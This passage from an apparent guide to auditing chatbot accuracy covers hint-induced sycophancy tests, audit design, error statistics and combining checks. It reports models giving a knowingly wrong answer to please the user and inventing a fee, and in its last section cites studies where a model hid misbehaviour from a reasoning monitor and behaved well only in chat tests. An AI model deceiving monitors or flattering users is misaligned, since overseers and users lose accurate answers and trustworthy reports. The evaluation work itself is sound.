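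The researchers tested this on 500 school maths problems per model. They added a confident but wrong hint, which lowered accuracy, and then audited the answers. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor pointed out the contradiction without supplying the right answer, and Llama changed its answer to 45.

| Model | Without a hint | With a wrong hint | After the audit |
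|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

In the Llama example, the audit may not explain all of the improvement. The auditor also told the model not to prioritise outside hints, and that instruction alone might have been enough. The comparison was with a single unaudited answer, so it can't separate the effect of the audit from that of the instruction.

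Chang and Geng also report that a polite auditor did worse than an authoritative one on these problems. With the polite auditor, Claude's accuracy fell to 94.4 percent, below its score before the audit. But the two auditors differed in what they said as well as in tone. In the paper's example, the polite auditor praised a correct calculation and then suggested that the wrong hint might reflect a missing fee, and Claude invented one.

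The method worked less well on 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected 77 to 91 percent of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of those remained after the retry. Models also abandoned 21 to 32 percent of their correct answers. Overall, accuracy rose by 9.7 points for Llama and 8.0 for Claude but fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o. (Taken at face value, the separate rates would imply a gain of about 9 points for GPT-4o, so the paper may define them differently.)

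The choice of judge affected these results too. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge of the same responses, Claude's apparent rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 17.1 to 33.3 percent. All five models in this part of the study are now old, but anyone repeating it with newer models would still need to compare judges.

In 51 of the causal cases, no version of the audit corrected any of the models. Their reasoning was well structured and led to their conclusions, but it contained the same bias. An auditor who sees only the reasoning therefore has nothing to object to. If a chatbot starts from the misprinted dorvanol leaflet, every later step can follow correctly from the wrong dose. To find the error, someone has to check the dose against a correct source.

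## Combining the checks into an audit and reading its result

Every check misses some kind of error, so an audit usually needs several. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether patients can rely on a chatbot for questions about their medicines. How the hospital chooses questions, grades answers and counts errors can affect the result as much as which checks it uses.

### Planning the test

The questions should resemble those that patients will ask, including vague ones and ones with a false assumption. The hospital could draw them at random from its helpline records. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends including leading questions and prompts that imitate malicious users in audits of false news claims, because the stakes are highest in those cases. Such prompts help measure misuse, but they could overstate the error rate for ordinary patients, so an evaluator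 should report their results separately.

Before testing, pharmacists write the correct answers, each with a source and a date. They also settle the grading rules, such as whether "ask your pharmacist" counts as an error or an abstention, and whether a correct dose without an essential warning passes. If they did this after seeing the model's answers, a well-written answer could influence the standard.

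The graders should not know which model wrote which answer. A program can also remove headers and bold text, as long as the claims stay the same. A few test answers that pair both polished and plain writing with correct and incorrect content will show whether the graders still reward polish.

The hospital then asks each question several times and in several wordings, always in a new conversation. It uses the same settings that patients will use, because settings can change the result. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and then tested it for self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice while reasoning was on, but its behaviour showed a clear shift when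 reasoning was switched off.

### Testing the audit itself

A null test compares a model with itself. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If two runs of the hospital's chatbot differ by 3 points, a 3-point lead over a rival may be only run-to-run variation. For a positive control, the evaluator adds answers with known errors, such as a doubled dose, and counts how many the graders catch.

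*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used both controls to test whether ways of running a model more cheaply make its answers worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 without knowing which version of the model had written it. In the null test, two sets of answers from the unmodified model to the same 220 prompts differed by an average of 0.05 points, which is compatible with no difference. The positive controls were two modifications that had lowered ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the measured losses were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new test included harder problems. Another null test exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

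Kaplan also decided in advance that differences below 0.3 points were too small to matter. Two versions counted as equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lay within 0.3 points of zero. Without such a rule, readers can mistake an audit that was too small to detect a difference for evidence that there is none.

The report should break the errors down by kind and subject. In Kaplan's test, a heavily compressed version of the model lost 0.5 points on English prose but 1.1 on multi-step maths, a difference that an overall average would hide. The hospital would want separate counts for wrong doses, outdated advice, unsupported claims, refusals and contradictions between runs.

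### Full Fact's 22 questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports an audit of this type. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff annotated the responses by hand, and the charity published its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix, so outsiders can dispute the marking.

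They scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality covers accuracy and evidence, and transparency covers sources and stated uncertainty. Timeliness is whether the information is current, and consistency is whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent. The report's title describes a chatbot that is wrong one day and right the next, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

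A changed answer is a fault only if the facts have stayed the same. If the government raised a benefit in week five, a chatbot that gave the old figure throughout would be consistent, but it would be wrong for the second half of the test. Auditors therefore have to update the benchmark answers whenever the facts change.

Repeating the questions daily makes occasional errors much easier to find. A chatbot that gets a question wrong on a random 10 percent of days has a 90 percent chance of passing a one-day test, but less than a 0.1 percent chance of passing every day for 70 days. Full Fact's audit can therefore show that particular errors happen, and how often on these questions. But 22 questions are too few to establish a chatbot's general error rate or distinguish two models of similar quality.

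The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on a separate set of questions for the UK public sector and also found them inconsistent.

*LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric from Howard University for judging how a decision-maker would interpret a response, not just whether it is factually correct. Raters scored 240 responses, mostly about naval decisions, on six five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for plausibility, help with understanding and usefulness for action into a score for surface quality. They found that 14.6 percent of the responses combined high surface quality with little indication of their sources or assumptions.

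Readers are most likely to trust those responses more than they should, so the rubric could help an evaluator decide what to check first. It can't replace Full Fact's benchmark answers, because a response with an invented source might still score well for showing its basis. Agreement among the raters was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.04 and 0.23 on the six scales. Nias and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the responses, but a different group of raters might still have picked out different responses.

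### Why 1,540 answers are not 1,540 pieces of evidence

If Full Fact asked a model all 22 questions on each of 70 days, it collected 1,540 answers. But a model that has learned an outdated voter ID rule may get the question about that rule wrong on all 70 days, and those 70 errors would reveal only one gap in its knowledge.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of chance variation in a score. For n questions, each asked K times, the variance of the average score is

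(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variation in difficulty between questions and W is the average variation between answers to the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 22 questions, the 95 percent margins of error would be:

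| Calculation | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Each question asked once | ±21 points |
| Each question asked 70 times | ±12 points |
| 1,540 answers wrongly treated as independent | ±2.5 points |

More repeats would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave the margin at about 12 points. The EBU and BBC audit has a similar limitation because its thousands of answers are based on only 30 common questions.

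The right margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In Miller's example, the margin for the 22 questions alone would be about 2 points. The 12-point margin is for the wider population and assumes that the 22 questions are a random sample of it. If an evaluator picks questions for their importance, that assumption fails, and no formula can correct for it.

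Resampling by question is a practical way to calculate the wider margin. A program draws 22 questions at random from the 22, allowing repeats, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It takes every answer to each drawn question, calculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the scores is the interval. Kaplan resampled whole questions this way in the fine-tuning study, where each question had six paraphrases. The same principle applies to any group of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

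With few questions, even these intervals can be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when a model answers every question correctly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or, for simple scores, the Wilson interval. For a model with 22 correct answers out of 22, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 22/(22 + 1.96²), or about 85 percent.

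### Comparing models on the same questions

An evaluator can often detect a smaller difference between two models by comparing them question by question. Suppose model A answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 150. If the evaluator treats these as two separate samples, A's lead is 5 points with a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance.

Now suppose that both models are right on 145 questions, only A on 15, only B on 5, and neither on 35. The models differ on just 20 questions, and A wins 15 of them. The standard error of the lead is then

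√((20/200 − 0.05²) / 200) ≈ 2.2 points

which gives a margin of 4.3, and the lead is no longer easy to put down to chance. Pairing works because both models face the same easy and hard questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

Averaging several answers to each question helps further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that doing both reduces the smallest statistically significant difference on a test of 164 programming problems from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Detecting small differences still requires many questions. In another example, Miller calculates that an audit would need about 969 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

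Comparing five models means testing ten pairs. If the models were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore corrects for the number of comparisons as well as pairing results by question.

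Neither method deals with a biased judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small when evaluators ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Grading more answers with the same judge and prompt narrows the interval but doesn't remove this error. The money is better spent regrading some of the answers with other judges and prompts.

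### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A check based on repeated sampling flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 15 percent of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 27 | 43 | 37% |
| Passed | 4 | 153 | 157 | 2.5% |

The check catches four out of five errors, but most of the answers it flags are right because right answers outnumbered wrong ones nine to one. A flag is therefore a reason to look an answer up rather than reject it. A pass is more informative here, since it lowers the chance of an error from 10 percent to 2.5 percent.

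That reassurance depends on which errors the chatbot makes. In the next table, 20 answers are still wrong, but some of them are shared errors, which the check never flags because they recur in every sample. It still flags 80 percent of the other errors and 15 percent of the right answers.

| Shared errors among the 20 | Answers flagged | Wrong answers among them | Answers passed | Wrong answers among them |
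|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 16 (37%) | 157 | 4 (2.5%) |
| 10 | 35 | 8 (23%) | 165 | 12 (7.3%) |
| 20 | 27 | 0 | 173 | 20 (11.6%) |

In the last row, an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong than one picked at random from all 200, because the check has removed only right answers. An evaluator who measured the 80 percent catch rate on scattered errors would not expect this.

A second check helps most if it can detect errors that the first one missed. In the middle row, 12 of the 165 passed answers are wrong. Assume that the second check, like the first, catches 80 percent of the errors its method can detect and wrongly flags 15 percent of right answers, independently of the first. If it also relies on repeated sampling, it can't detect the ten shared errors, and about 7.4 percent of the answers that pass both checks are still wrong. If it compares the answers with a correct leaflet,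 it can detect all 12 errors, and the share falls to 1.8 percent. In both cases, the two checks together flag about 50 of the 180 right answers.

The catch rate is uncertain. If the hospital measured it by catching 16 of 20 wrong answers, the Wilson interval runs from 58 to 92 percent. Someone should also look up a random sample of the answers that pass, since any missed errors are among them. The sample can't be very small, because fifty passes with no errors are still compatible with an error rate of about 7 percent.

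### Choosing the checks

The costs in this table are rough and relative. People's time usually costs more than extra model calls, so checks that need experts are among the most expensive.

| Check | What it catches | What it needs | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Answers that vary by chance | Several samples and a way to compare meanings | Low | Shared errors |
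| Ask related questions | Answers that contradict each other | A known relation between the answers | Low to medium | False answers that fit together |
| Dispute the answer | Collapse and sycophancy | Correct answers, plus true and false corrections | Medium | Errors the model never gives up |
| Compare with a source | Unsupported claims and bad citations | A current, reliable document | Medium | Errors and gaps in the source |
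| Add a hint or edit the reasoning | Stated reasons that leave out an influence | Matched prompts or edited reasoning | Medium | Influences that nobody tests |
| Grade the steps | Invalid steps, even behind a right answer | An expert, a model judge or a formal proof checker | Medium to high | False starting assumptions |
| Grade against verified answers | Wrong answers, including shared errors | Answers that experts have confirmed | High | Questions outside the test |

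The hospital could run the quick checks on every answer and have pharmacists look up the flagged answers, a sample of those that passed, and every answer that contains a dose. Only the answers that contain a dose would be fully protected from shared errors.

If the hospital can't afford verified answers, it can still measure how stable the chatbot is and how closely it follows the leaflets. It should then report those results as stability and agreement with the leaflets, not as accuracy.

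### When developers train against the check

A published check can become a target for training. Suppose a developer rewards the chatbot for passing the repeated-sampling check. The chatbot could earn the reward by learning the right answers or by giving the same wrong answer every time. In the second case, the table of shared errors would describe the chatbot before and after training. Flags would fall from 43 to 27 and the chatbot would look more reliable, but it would still give 20 wrong answers, and the check would no longer catch any of them.

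Kaplan cites two experiments that produced similar results with other checks. Baker and co-authors penalised a model in training whenever another model caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model went on misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. MacDiarmid and co-authors found that safety training with chat-style prompts made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

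Training against a check can benefit users, for example if a developer reads Full Fact's report and corrects a chatbot's outdated voter ID advice. But the developer may have corrected only the answer to the published question, and a chatbot with web search could find the benchmark answer online. Publication doesn't guarantee even a correct answer to the published question. In an earlier trial, which Full Fact (2026) reported in August, several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

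Keeping the questions secret makes an audit harder to game. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by contrast, promises to publish the results in full. Varying the judges and their prompts also makes gaming harder. Messing estimates that evaluations designed to average out this variation leave about 43 percent less room for gaming.

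An evaluator can publish a random half of the questions and keep the other half private. Suppose a chatbot for patients scores 70 percent on both halves, and a year later its new version scores 90 percent on the published half and 74 percent on the private one. If each half has enough questions to rule out chance, the 4-point gain is the better estimate of how much the chatbot has improved for patients, and the other 16 points probably come from exposure to the published questions.
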